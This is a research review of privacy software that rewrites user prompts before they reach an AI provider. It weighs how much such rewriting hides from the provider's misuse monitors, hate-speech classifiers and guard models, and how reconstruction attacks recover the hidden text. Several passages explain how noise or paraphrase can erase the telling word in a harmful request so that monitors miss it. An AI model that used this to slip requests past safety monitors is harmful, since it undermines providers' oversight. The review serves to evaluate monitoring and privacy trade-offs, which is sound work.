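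The table gives the percentage of sensitive details that reached the provider in full or in part. A match of four characters counted as a partial leak.

| Method | Personal details | Passwords and keys | Identity implied by context | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 15.3 | 31.8 | 95.0 | 58.5 |
| Redaction and rephrasing | 13.9 | 31.6 | 94.1 | 55.8 |
| Answering on the device where possible | 6.3 | 24.2 | 46.8 | 59.9 |
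| All three | 0.6 | 6.4 | 43.6 | 31.3 |

The combined method leaked only 0.6% of personal details, but the software answered 94% of the prompts in that category on the device. The prompts it sent contained 6.3% of the personal details, and about a tenth of these leaked. By the same calculation, the leak rate in sent prompts was about half for company code and 93% for identity implied by context. Most of the improvement therefore came from sending fewer prompts. Random word substitution at ε = 4 changed only about 1.8% of eligible words and made little difference.

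Redaction also made the answers worse. In 78% of 50 comparisons on personal text, a small judge model chose the answer to the original prompt over the answer to the redacted one. Agyemang and colleagues didn't measure the quality of answers from the 3-billion-parameter model on the device, which handled most of the personal prompts.

For the 94% answered on the device, a provider would see neither the request nor the reply, so it would have nothing to monitor.

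### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Providers have begun to supply this kind of software. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal details in text. It is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, so the text can stay on the user's device. The model labels every token in one pass, using the words on both sides, and covers eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

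Privacy Filter does only the job of Prεεmpt's recogniser. According to OpenAI's (2026) model card, the surrounding software then masks each item, replaces it with a pseudonym or sends it for review. A developer could therefore combine Privacy Filter with FPE.

It aims to hide private people and leave public information visible. This could make misuse easier to detect than if every name were encrypted. If a user asks for a fake statement from a head of government, the provider would ideally still see which leader was named. The name of an ordinary scam victim would still be hidden, as it is with Prεεmpt.

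OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details in a standard set of artificial texts. On an unfamiliar kind of text, its F1 score, which combines missed details and false alarms, was 54% before further training and 96% afterwards. OpenAI warns that the model "is not an anonymization tool" and lists uncommon names, regional naming customs and new types of password among the things it may miss. People with names that were rare in the training data may therefore get less protection.

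OpenAI uses a version of the model in its own privacy work. A provider that applies it after receiving a prompt can check the original for misuse first and store only the masked text. The provider can still match the prompt against watchlists when it arrives, but the user has to trust the provider with the unmasked version. The stored text would have the same gaps for later investigators as if the user had masked it.

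### People whom the context identifies

None of these tools removes a description that identifies someone without naming them. Agyemang and colleagues give the example of a company's finance chief whose wife works at a competitor. Redaction can hide the company's name, but anyone who knows the couple may still recognise them. A judge model classified 19 of 20 such prompts as identifying the person in their original form, 19 after redaction and all 20 after rephrasing, so neither method helped. The sample was small and the judge was a 3-billion-parameter model, but the reason is clear enough, since the user was asking about the relationships themselves.

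Context can also reveal a secret when every word is harmless on its own. Prεεmpt would not change "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage" because it contains no name or number, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. Ganesh and colleagues argue that removing listed items can therefore give users a false sense of safety. They consider this approach suitable for someone who wants help with casual emails, but not for an employee working with confidential documents.

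The same weakness could help the provider investigate the message to Anna Keller. If the prompt mentions her old school, her town and her husband's recent death, a human reviewer might work out who she is and warn her. An automated check against a watchlist of names and phone numbers would still find no match. The provider would also have to identify someone whose identity the user's software had tried to hide, and the same technique would work on innocent users' prompts.

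## What a provider can reconstruct from rewritten text

A provider that can reconstruct the original text from a rewritten prompt can check it for misuse almost as if the user had sent it unchanged, but it can also read whatever the user was trying to hide. Reconstruction doesn't violate differential privacy, because it only post-processes the rewritten text. But at privacy budgets that leave text readable, the guarantee allows an attacker to learn nearly everything. Researchers attack the rewriting methods to find out how much an attacker would learn in practice.

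### Guessing the most probable original

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, attacked CusText+ and SanText+, two methods that replace words at random with probabilities anyone can calculate. For each rewritten word y, their attack picks the original word x with the highest value of

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x)

An attacker who sees the word y can score each possible original word x by multiplying the chance that the software turns x into y by how common x is. Suppose the software turns "surgeon" into "physician" 20% of the time and "doctor" into "physician" 10% of the time, but "doctor" is five times as common as "surgeon". An attacker who sees "physician" should guess "doctor", because it is 2.5 times as likely as "surgeon" to be the original word.

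The attacker needs a sample of similar text to estimate how common each word is. Tong and colleagues used 1,000 sentences, separate from the ones they attacked. A second version of the attack uses a BERT model to score how well each of the ten best candidates fits the surrounding rewritten words.

On film reviews that CusText+ had rewritten at ε = 4, the attack recovered 50% of the words when it used the surrounding words as context and about 47% when it didn't, so context added little. The paper reports a 46.4% relative improvement over the best earlier attack, which must therefore have recovered about 34%.

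SanText+ lost most of its protection over a narrow range of ε. The attack without context recovered 18% of words in film reviews at ε = 2 and 84% at ε = 3.2. For news articles, the figures were 22% and 89%. Many of the words recovered at ε = 3.2 were probably ones that SanText+ had left unchanged, since with weak noise the best guess is usually the word in the rewritten text.

The simpler attack took up to five minutes per 1,000 words and the contextual one up to 25. A 100-word prompt would therefore take up to half a minute with the simpler attack and up to two and a half minutes with the contextual one, which is too slow for real-time checks but possible in offline analysis. The attacks lost their advantage over earlier ones when the sample came from a different kind of text. A provider would rarely have this problem, because it receives plenty of unaltered prompts from other users.

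These attacks work one word at a time, so they are awkward to use on paraphrases. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) applied them to a rewriting method based on Llama 2, but first had to match up the tokens of texts with different lengths.

### Asking a language model to undo the noise

A provider could also ask a language model to restore the text. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) tests this on SanText+, 1-Diffractor, the algorithm of Feyisetan and colleagues, and a variant of it with a different distance measure. The attacker knows the method and the privacy budget, rewrites three sample texts with the same software, and shows the model each original alongside its rewritten version before giving it the target text.

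The experiments used 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten authors, 709 posts from a mental-health forum and 12,283 Enron emails. The table shows the Yelp results with GPT-4o mini as the repair model. The author scores are out of 100 and come from classifiers retrained on the same kind of text. The score on the original reviews was 95.

| Method | ε per word | Similarity to original, before and after repair | Author score, before and after repair |
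|---|---|---|---|
| Feyisetan and colleagues | 1 | 0.17 → 0.24 | 73.5 → 25.6 |
| Feyisetan and colleagues | 20 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| SanText+ | 1 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 82.9 → 68.6 |
| 1-Diffractor | 0.1 | 0.51 → 0.65 | 88.4 → 80.8 |
| 1-Diffractor | 1 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 92.3 → 88.3 |

The repaired reviews were closer in meaning to the originals but harder to trace to their authors. In the first row, the classifier had identified most authors from near-gibberish, presumably by the reviews' length and punctuation, and the repair removed those clues. For a classifier trained only on ordinary text, the same repair model had mixed effects on the score for the Yelp reviews but raised it in every test on the Enron emails. On emails rewritten by 1-Diffractor at ε = 0.1, the repair raised the score from 8.7 to 29.2, compared with 38.0 on the originals.

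A provider that repairs a prompt still has the unrepaired version, so it can read the repaired version for meaning and use the unrepaired one to link accounts. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that users repair a text themselves before releasing it, so that the provider receives only the repaired version.

That would leave the monitor with fluent text that is partly invented. In one Enron email, the writer says they have class all day on Saturday. SanText+ at ε = 3 turned this into a phrase about "hannibal" and a "headache day". GPT-4o mini then repaired the phrase to say that Hannibal had a terrible headache, and a reviewer reading that sentence would have no reason to suspect that Hannibal was invented.

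The mental-health posts come closest to a safety test, because a classifier had to sort them into four categories, one of which was suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The classifier's score usually fell after GPT-4o mini repaired the text, for example from 63.4 to 53.5 on text rewritten with Feyisetan and colleagues' algorithm at ε = 1. Meisenbacher and colleagues interpret this drop as lost information, but it may be an artefact. The test set had only about 71 posts, and the same two scores recur across several methods with no variation between training runs. These repeated scores would occur if the classifiers always chose the most common category and the test sets before and after repair contained different posts.

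The repair models may also have seen the Yelp reviews and Enron emails in training, which would make them easier to reconstruct than a new prompt. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, had already shown that models could connect rewritten texts with the originals in their training data.

### From a success rate to an empirical ε

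The matching test by Li and colleagues puts different methods on a common scale. The attacker sees a rewritten text and two candidate originals, each equally likely to be the real one. Under ε-LDP, no attacker can pick correctly more than e^ε/(e^ε + 1) of the time. An attacker who succeeds with probability p therefore shows that

ε ≥ ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% gives an empirical ε of 0. A rate of 75% gives 1.1, the same ε as in the salary survey with two coin flips, and 90% gives 2.2.

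Li and colleagues ran 10,000 trials for each setting. To allow for luck, they calculated the empirical ε from the lowest statistically plausible success rate instead of the observed one. Even an attacker who was right every time would produce an empirical ε of only about 7.54, because 10,000 correct answers can't rule out an error rate of one in 1,900.

The approach extends LDP-Auditor, which Arcolezi designed for data such as survey answers (*Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, 2023). The choice of decoy matters for text, unlike for simple randomised response, where every wrong answer is an equally good decoy. Li and colleagues mostly chose candidates with very different meanings, which makes the attack easier. When they also tried similar candidates on one dataset, the empirical ε changed but the ranking of the methods did not. Similar candidates are more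 relevant to a misuse monitor, which has to distinguish a request to test a lock from a request to defeat one.

An empirical ε is also an average over many pairs of texts for one attacker, while the formal ε covers the worst pair and every attacker. A high empirical ε doesn't necessarily mean that a provider can build a good monitor. At 2.2, the attacker is wrong one time in ten, and a monitor that wrongly flagged a tenth of innocent prompts would be unusable.

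Across four datasets of flight queries, film reviews, voice commands and customer reviews, ADePT and DP-BART scored close to 0. DP-Prompt and DP-MLM scored much higher, and their scores rose with the privacy budget, ε. Much of the difference arises because ε covers a whole sentence in ADePT and DP-BART but a single token in DP-Prompt and DP-MLM. DP-Prompt splits the voice command "listen to westbam alumb allergic on google music" into 12 tokens and DP-MLM splits it into eight, so at ε = 250 per token their total budgets are 3,000 and 2,000. DP-Prompt returned the command word for word, while DP-MLM returned "track to adam al a on google music".

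The budget's unit doesn't explain everything, because the ranking on the flight queries stayed the same after Li and colleagues converted all the budgets to totals per sentence. The language model that rewrites the text can also destroy information on its own, without the noise. The GPT-2 paraphraser gave "The" a 72% probability of being the first word when it rewrote the voice command at ε = 2500, and it produced sentences such as "The people are on the internet". The paraphraser's empirical ε barely changed with the budget.

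DP-BART's outputs became harder to trace to the original text when the noise got weaker. At ε = 1000, different runs on the same text gave similar outputs. At ε = 2500, DP-BART often produced memorised stock phrases, such as "The following is a rush transcript." A user who raises ε to get a better answer may therefore send a prompt that neither the provider's model nor its monitor can use.

*Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that comparing ways of training models privately requires direct measurement. In its experiments, reconstruction attacks were a better guide than the usual test of whether an attacker can tell which texts a model was trained on.

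### Randomising every character

*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scrambles the spelling of a prompt and relies on the provider's model to repair the text before carrying out the task. The researchers expect the model to recover common words easily, but rare ones, such as surnames and phone numbers, only by luck.

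The method is k-ary randomised response, which extends the coin-flip survey from two possible answers to k. Here k is 94, the number of printable characters on a standard English keyboard, not counting the space. The device keeps each character with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 93)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93, chosen at random. In one example, "correspondence" became "cbrr/MpondenXe", which the model repaired correctly. The name "Harlan" became "W_rlan", which the model changed to "Halld".

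This is a form of metric LDP in which the distance between two words of equal length is the number of characters that differ. At ε = 5.5, if two six-letter words have no matching letters, one can be up to e^33 (about 200 trillion) times as likely as the other to produce a given output, so the formal guarantee gives almost no protection. In practice, the protection comes from names and numbers being hard to predict. If a string is completely random, the attacker can do no better than guess that every character was left unchanged.

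Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested the method on 1,304 medical records, averaging 22 personal details each, and on 10,000 Enron emails, averaging eight. The table gives the results for the medical records with GPT-4o mini. The third column is the calculated chance that a random six-character string survives intact.

| ε per character | Chance that a character survives | Chance that six random characters survive | Personal details recovered | Other words recovered |
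|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 61% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 42.9% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 14% | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 81% | 29% | 33.9% | 83.1% |
| 6.5 | 88% | 46% | 64.0% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 97% | 91.1% | 96.9% |

At ε = 5.5, the model recovered ordinary words about four times as often as personal details. The gap was much smaller at ε = 6.5 and almost gone at ε = 10. Batan Arachchige and colleagues used the real word lengths and found that recovery of personal details stayed close to the random baseline on both datasets and with both models they tested.

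On the Enron emails, GPT-4o mini recovered roughly 20–25% of personal details at ε = 5.5, with usefulness at about 80%. Llama 3.1 8B needed ε = 6 to reach about 75% usefulness, and recovered around 30% of personal details on both datasets. Usefulness was measured by comparing summaries of the original and repaired texts, which is more forgiving than counting exact words.

The model restored single names more often than full names, and cities and states more often than street addresses. It also restored hospital names fairly often, because they follow familiar patterns. Asking GPT-4o mini to repair the text a second time at ε = 5.5 raised the recovery of personal details only from 17.9% to 19.3%.

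The results depend on the repair model, and both models used here are much less capable than current ones. Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend choosing ε by testing against a strong model, since a setting that prevents a weak model from reconstructing the text may not work against its successor.

### Reading the request without the names

These studies measured how well an attacker could recover words, match texts or identify authors, and how well models could do ordinary tasks such as summarising. None of them tested misuse detection, but their results give some idea of what a monitor could read.

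Selective recovery suits a monitor that looks for harmful content. If the software scrambled the request for a message telling Anna Keller to move her savings, the repaired version would probably still mention a bank, an urgent transfer and a new account, but her name and phone number would usually be wrong. The provider would learn about as much as it does with Prεεmpt, and the user's device wouldn't need to recognise which words were names. The method also preserves word lengths, so in "How do I get into her account?" the provider could rule out "my" even if every letter of "her" had changed.

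However, the repair favours the most predictable word, and misuse may depend on the one surprising word in a sentence. At ε = 5.5, the first letter of "bomb" changes 28% of the time. The remaining letters fit "comb" and "tomb" equally well, so the model relies on context. If the rest of the sentence is harmless, it may produce a harmless word.

Monitors lose more evidence in cybersecurity, where it often consists of rare strings. Batan Arachchige and colleagues include IP addresses, software versions and configuration settings among the items a user might want to hide. At ε = 5.5, a five-digit number that identifies a software flaw survives only 20% of the time. The monitor could tell that someone wanted to exploit a flaw, but usually not which one. The same problem affects code, because a model can restore a common command but can't reliably guess an arbitrary file name or port number. The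 user would also get a worse answer, which might discourage both programmers and attackers from using the method for code.

Studies of ordinary spelling errors give mixed evidence on whether repairing text helps a classifier. Hassan and Wong (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, built a spelling corrector for medical text that protects technical terms and leaves a word alone when its confidence is low. It recovered about 80% of the accuracy that a topic classifier had lost to spelling errors, but that loss was less than one percentage point. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the repair of corrupted words in eight combinations of model and task. Repair did not significantly improve any of them and made one significantly worse.

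As with redaction, the context left after rewriting can still identify someone. *RedacBench* (2026) cites evidence that language models can infer someone's profession, health and relationships from text with no explicit identifiers. In *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), which tested another kind of prompt-rewriting software, human annotators judged that 24–53% of the sensitive information could still be inferred.

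A provider with a list of candidates can do better still. Suppose it has a watchlist of 10,000 ten-digit phone numbers and looks for entries that match a scrambled number in at least eight places. At ε = 5.5, it would catch about 45% of the listed numbers and wrongly match about one unlisted number in 2,500. This would let it find some reported scam numbers, which Prεεmpt's encryption prevents. It could look for a journalist's sources or a clinic's patients in the same way.

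Repetition weakens the protection further, because the software scrambles each occurrence of a name separately. At ε = 5.5, a six-letter surname that appears once comes through unchanged 14% of the time. If it appears five times, an attacker who lines up the copies and takes the most common character in each position recovers it about 87% of the time. A medical record, a long email thread, or a week of prompts about the same person could easily repeat a surname that often.

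## Detecting hate speech and machine-written text after privacy rewriting

Few researchers have tested whether a classifier can still detect harmful text after privacy software has rewritten it. The study closest to the provider's problem is *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (HSD stands for hate speech detection). Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) rewrote social media posts with seven existing tools and one of their own, then measured how well classifiers could still detect hate speech.

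### Hateful posts by known authors

Meisenbacher and colleagues needed posts with known authors to measure privacy as well as detection. They started with a collection of about 22,000 Reddit comments, in which a comment counted as hate speech only if it matched a keyword search. They rewrote the 1,154 comments by the 25 most frequent posters and also tested a larger set by 50 posters. Of the 1,154 comments, 32% were hateful. They also used 6,792 tweets by ten people. Three of the ten wrote 97% of the tweets, and 30% of all the tweets were hateful.

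The researchers were concerned that a hate-speech classifier might learn to recognise the people who post hate speech. They trained BERT to detect hateful posts, then trained a simpler model to predict each post's author from BERT's internal representation of it. On Twitter, the predictions were right 88% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the most prolific author. But accuracy was already 84% using BERT without any hate-speech training, and on Reddit the training slightly reduced accuracy. Most of the information about authors was therefore present in BERT's representations before the hate-speech training.

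For each rewriting tool, Meisenbacher and colleagues trained new hate-speech classifiers on data that included rewritten posts, then tested them on other rewritten posts. They rewrote about two-thirds of the Twitter training posts, but apparently only about 900 of the roughly 22,000 Reddit training comments. The Reddit results are therefore closer to those of an ordinary classifier that starts receiving rewritten text.

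The table gives some of the results for Twitter and for the Reddit set with 25 authors. The author columns show how often the simpler model identified the author from the new classifier's representation of a rewritten post. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Reddit: hate-speech score | Reddit: author guessed | Twitter: hate-speech score | Twitter: author guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 89.0 | 39.8 | 91.0 | 88.2 |
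| Presidio, names replaced by labels | 90.2 | 39.0 | 87.6 | 83.5 |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with labels | 89.0 | 36.7 | 87.5 | 84.2 |
| SanText, ε = 1 | 77.6 | 11.8 | 69.7 | 49.4 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 73.4 | 18.8 | 79.7 | 69.5 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 25 | 75.3 | 24.2 | 82.2 | 71.2 |
| DP-BART, ε = 1000 | 70.0 | 4.8 | 69.6 | 48.5 |
| DP-BART, ε = 2000 | 69.0 | 5.9 | 69.7 | 47.3 |
| AgnoSpeech, two layers | 87.3 | 16.9 | 83.9 | 72.9 |
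| AgnoSpeech, three layers | 89.3 | 22.7 | 85.6 | 75.1 |
| Always the most common answer | about 68 | 8.2 | about 70 | 53.1 |

The paper's results table labels the ε = 25 row as DP-BART, but the experiment's description shows that it is DP-MLM, which replaces words one at a time using the sentence as context. The ε values for SanText and DP-MLM apply to each word or token, while those for DP-BART apply to the whole post.

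### What the scores mean for detection

The hate-speech score is micro-F1, which with two possible labels is the percentage of posts the classifier labels correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about 68% on Reddit and 70% on Twitter. DP-BART's scores are almost identical to these, so its output gave the classifiers little or no usable information for detecting hate speech, even at a privacy budget of 2,000.

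SanText is the only method in the comparison that uses metric LDP. On Twitter, it reduced both hate speech detection and author identification to chance. On Reddit, at ε = 1, the hate speech classifier kept about 45% of its advantage over guessing, while the author model kept about 11%. The Reddit labels may explain part of the difference, because a single surviving keyword could identify a hateful comment.

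On Twitter, DP-MLM weakened hate-speech detection and author identification by about the same amount. Its noise removed evidence a monitor needs along with evidence a user wants to hide. At ε = 10, the hate-speech classifier kept 46% of its advantage over guessing, and the author-identification model kept 47%. At ε = 25, they kept 58% and 52%, respectively. On Reddit, detection declined more than author identification did.

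Meisenbacher and colleagues combine detection and privacy into one number:

trade-off = (H_after − H_guess) / (H_before − H_guess) − average of (m_after / m_before)

H is the hate-speech score before or after rewriting, and H_guess is the score for always giving the most common answer. Each m is one of four privacy measures, such as the accuracy of author guesses, and lower values mean more privacy. A positive trade-off means the gain in privacy was larger than the loss in detection.

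The published trade-offs make the noisiest methods look better than they are. For DP-BART at ε = 1000 on the Reddit comments by 25 authors, the paper reports a trade-off of 0.35. That requires an H_guess of about 16%, the figure the paper lists for the most common answer in a test of authorship. With the correct H_guess of 68%, the trade-off is about −0.31. The same correction lowers the best result for the researchers' own tool only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56.

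One of the four privacy measures is also doubtful because it uses an author classifier trained only on original posts. On Twitter, the classifier's score fell from 87.2% to 11.2% after Presidio replaced only names and similar details with labels. Always guessing the most prolific author would have scored far higher, and the simpler model still identified the author of the same rewritten tweets 83.5% of the time. The drop probably reflects a problem with the test, since a provider could easily retrain its classifier.

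### Keeping the words the detector needs

AgnoSpeech, the researchers' own tool, does much better because it decides what to delete by asking what a hate-speech classifier needs. It has three layers:

1. It removes names and other direct identifiers.
2. It scores each remaining word by how much it contributes to detecting hate speech, and keeps the top 60%. The slower version, shown in the table, does this by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes.
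3. It puts some of the deleted words back at random to make the text easier to read. A setting called intensity, between 0 and 1, is the chance that each deleted word returns.

If the second layer deletes four words from a ten-word comment, an intensity of 0.25 brings back one of them on average. The paper doesn't state which intensity produced its results. On the Reddit comments by 25 authors, the third layer cut perplexity from 4,215 to 1,213, compared with 377 for the originals. It also raised the accuracy of the author guesses from 16.9% to 22.7%, because some restored words helped identify the writer.

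AgnoSpeech offers no differential-privacy guarantee, and it would be hard to use on prompts. A language model usually needs the other 40% of the words to answer a question. The user's device would also need a classifier for every kind of misuse the provider looks for, to select which words to keep. An honest user might accept this, but someone planning a fraud would have no reason to install software that keeps the words most likely to reveal it.

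### Classifiers trained only on ordinary text

Providers may not retrain their monitors for every rewriting tool. *Tau-Eval* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2025) examined this situation by training classifiers on original text and testing them on rewritten text. It compared Presidio with eight language models prompted either to replace personal details or to disguise the author's style. None of these methods uses differential privacy. The table shows F1 scores for toxic comments and hate speech, and accuracy for fraudulent emails, all out of 100.

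| Rewriting | Toxic comments | Hate speech | Fraudulent emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 83.0 | 99.7 |
| Presidio | 75.7 | 80.0 | 97.1 |
| Language models replacing personal details | 53.2–69.4 | 41.6–57.5 | 92.0–98.8 |
| Language models disguising style | 49.9–59.3 | 52.7–66.0 | 94.1–96.8 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.8 |

The instruction to replace personal details also required the models to preserve the original meaning and tone, but hate-speech detection still fell close to chance. Loiseau and colleagues think the likely cause is safety training, which makes models less likely to repeat harmful content. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) also raises the possibility that a model asked only to paraphrase offensive text will remove the slurs, profanity and aggressive tone.

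This kind of loss may matter less to a provider than it seems from the scores. If the user's software softens a request for an abusive message, the provider's model also receives the softened request and may write something milder. The user could avoid this by paraphrasing with a model that has little safety training, but the abusive wording would then be more likely to reach the monitor.

Fraud detection still worked after nearly every kind of rewriting, probably because a fraudulent email has a recognisable story as well as recognisable words. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that detectors that compare embeddings caught as many phishing emails after a language model had rewritten them as before. The paper's own detector redacts personal details before sending text to outside services, but deliberately keeps brand names and the domains in links. Privacy Filter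 treats web addresses as personal details, so it could remove some of this evidence.

Hakim and colleagues also set phishing detectors to flag 1% of legitimate emails in older public collections, then tested them on a newer collection. The trained classifiers flagged 20.2–22.9% of legitimate emails there. They could still rank phishing above ordinary mail, but the ordinary mail had changed, so the cut-off was in the wrong place. Any monitor that receives rewritten prompts could have the same problem. Rewriting changes harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so a cut-off chosen on original prompts might produce many more false alarms or far fewer detections on rewritten ones.

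Retraining on rewritten text can recover some of the loss. When Mattern and colleagues replaced words in film reviews at ε = 12, a sentiment classifier trained on original text scored 0.50 on the rewritten reviews. One trained on rewritten reviews scored 0.60, compared with 0.71 for the original reviews. To do the same, a provider would have to collect or create labelled examples of rewritten misuse for each tool and privacy budget.

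Classifiers may not need retraining if posts are pseudonymised carefully. In *Cloaked Classifiers*, Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues (2024) replaced personal details by hand in extremist posts from Telegram, forums and other social media. A classifier trained on the original posts then rated how strongly each post called for action, on a five-level scale. It scored 64.6 on the original English posts and 65.2 on the pseudonymised ones. In French, the scores were 65.7 and 67.9. These differences are within the normal variation between training runs.

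This result is encouraging for systems such as Prεεmpt, because a call to action is closer to harmful intent than a slur is. But Riabi and colleagues left the names of public figures and most organisations unchanged, and chose substitutes that preserved wordplay and cultural references. Software that replaces every name at random would lose some of those clues.

### How rewriting removes the telling word

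An older experiment suggests why noisy rewriting causes classifiers to miss harmful text. In *Crowdsourcing on Sensitive Data with Privacy-Preserving Text Rewriting*, Mouhammad, Daxenberger and colleagues (2023) studied whether companies could safely send private text to online workers for labelling. They rewrote flight enquiries, voice commands and titles of hotel reviews with a method based on ADePT, which adds noise to a representation of the whole text. They used ε = 10,000, the smallest value they tried that kept the text minimally useful. Five workers then labelled each text.

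For the flight enquiries, the workers had to pick out questions about fares. These made up 29.4% of the originals, but the workers found only 13.1% after the rewriting. Mouhammad and colleagues found that most of the errors were missed cases rather than false alarms. They counted words that usually indicate a question about price, such as "fare", "cost" and "cheapest". In the enquiries about fares, these words appeared 232 times before the rewriting and 104 times afterwards. In the other enquiries, the count barely changed, from 21 to 24.

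The workers did much better on the voice commands, with an F1 score of 0.94 compared with 0.55 for the flight enquiries. They had to find requests to add a song to a playlist, and "add" and "playlist" appeared 520 times in those requests before the rewriting and 596 times afterwards. Mouhammad and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to how common the words were. The rewriting model learns from sample text and is more likely to lose words that are rare in it. Fare questions made up only 4.3% of the flight model's sample.

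Small differences between categories added to the errors. For example, "How much is the cheapest flight from Pittsburgh to Baltimore?" is a request for a price, but changing "How much is" to "What is" makes it a request for a flight. Removing personal details without adding noise caused far fewer errors, with F1 scores of 0.93 or higher on all three kinds of text.

The same mechanism could hide misuse, although the experiment didn't test this. The name of a poison or a piece of malware is probably much rarer in a rewriting model's training text than "fare" is in questions about flights. If the rewriting replaced it with a more common word, the prompt might look harmless. Names and numbers also held up worst when Batan Arachchige and colleagues scrambled the spelling of prompts. But the provider's model wouldn't receive the rare word either, so it would often answer a different question from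 the one the malicious user asked.

Seeing several versions of a text can help, but only with the right decision rule. Mouhammad and colleagues rewrote each text three times at ε = 3,333 and asked three workers to label each version. A two-stage majority vote found very few fare questions, with an F1 score of 0.08. Counting a text as a fare question if at least one of its nine labels marked it as one raised the score to 0.45. By composition, the three versions use a total budget of about 10,000, so they give the user no more formal privacy than a single version at that budget. Workers did better with the single version, which scored 0.52.

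A monitor could apply the same rule when a user repeatedly sends new versions of a request, and flag the user if any version looks harmful. This would catch more misuse, but it would also raise the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent user who was only trying to get a readable answer.

### When privacy noise seemed to improve detection

*DP-MGTD* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect. It covers services that check whether a language model wrote a document. Users may not want to show such a service their medical records or financial reports, so the software first randomises names, dates, amounts and other details. It makes 30 versions of each document, with privacy budgets from 0.1 to 2.0, and a classifier examines how the changes affect the text.

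Detection improved with every method tested. For text by GPT-3.5 on scientific and technical subjects, the F1 score of a detector that uses the rank of each word in a language model's predictions rose from 0.42 to 0.77. Binoculars, a stronger detector, rose from 0.67 to 0.79, and a classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, rose from 0.67 to 0.99.

Wang and colleagues argue that the noise affects machine-written text differently from human writing, and that the 30 versions reveal this difference. They acknowledge that they have no mathematical explanation for it. The idea is plausible because a language model produces words that fit their context closely, and changing a name could disturb that fit in a distinctive way.

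But adding noise can't create new evidence about who wrote a text, because anyone with the original document could use the same software to produce the same 30 versions and apply the same classifier. The improvement must therefore come from better use of the evidence. For the detectors based on word statistics, Wang and colleagues compared a single score from the original text with a neural network trained on 90 measurements. RoBERTa's starting score of 0.67 is also what a classifier would get by labelling every document as machine-written, if half of them were. RoBERTa had apparently learned nothing from the originals, so almost any working method would have beaten it.

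The privacy is also weaker than the individual budgets suggest. If the service receives all 30 versions, their budgets add up to 31.5, so the full set could be up to about 48 trillion times as likely under one possible value of a detail as under another.

The effect is unlikely to carry over to detecting a user's intent. A language model's habits affect word choices throughout a document, so a detector can still find many small clues after the names have changed. Intent may depend on a single word or on something outside the text, in which case changing the names wouldn't reveal it. The method could be more useful for spotting accounts that send machine-written prompts in bulk.

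### From hateful posts to harmful prompts

A limited search of research preprints found no test of a provider's misuse classifier on prompts rewritten with metric LDP, though a company may have run one without publishing it. The hate-speech results are the closest available substitute, but harmful prompts differ from hateful posts in several ways that could make them easier or harder to detect.

A hateful post does harm through its words, and a few slurs or names of groups may be enough to identify it. A harmful prompt can be polite and technical, because the harm comes from what the user does with the answer. Rewriting that leaves the slurs in a tweet might still erase the difference between a question about securing a router and one about breaking into it. The provider can also check the model's reply and the account's earlier prompts, which a hate-speech classifier doesn't have.

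Misuse is also much rarer than hate speech was in these tests. On the original Reddit comments by 25 authors, the classifier wrongly flagged an average of 7.7% of each author's harmless comments. If it caught 80% of the hateful ones, and hate speech made up 30% of all comments, about four flags in five would be correct. At the same rates, if only one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, about one flag in 960 would be correct. The hate-speech scores therefore provide little evidence about whether a monitor could work at the much lower false-positive rates that a provider needs.

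General measures of text quality can't reliably show whether misuse is still detectable either. Loiseau and colleagues tested whether the similarity between original and rewritten text predicted how well the classifiers would do. They used a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. For BERTScore, a common similarity measure, the correlation was 0.52 for fraudulent emails but only 0.007 for hate speech. A rewriting tool that scores well on similarity could therefore still hide misuse.

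The classifiers in these studies were mostly small BERT-family models. A provider's monitor may be a much larger model, such as Claude, which can probably make more sense of damaged text. Malicious users can also adjust their software and try again, whereas the Reddit and Twitter users wrote their posts before anyone rewrote them.

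## How safety classifiers respond to reworded requests

Providers can check text with guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Like the hate-speech classifiers, a guard model may depend on particular words. Researchers can test this by rewording a text without changing its meaning and checking whether the label changes. If ordinary paraphrases change a guard model's label, the model is unlikely to be reliable on text that privacy software has randomised.

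### Six guard models and their verdicts on paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran this test on two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for hate speech research. The same model then paraphrased each answer several times and judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning.

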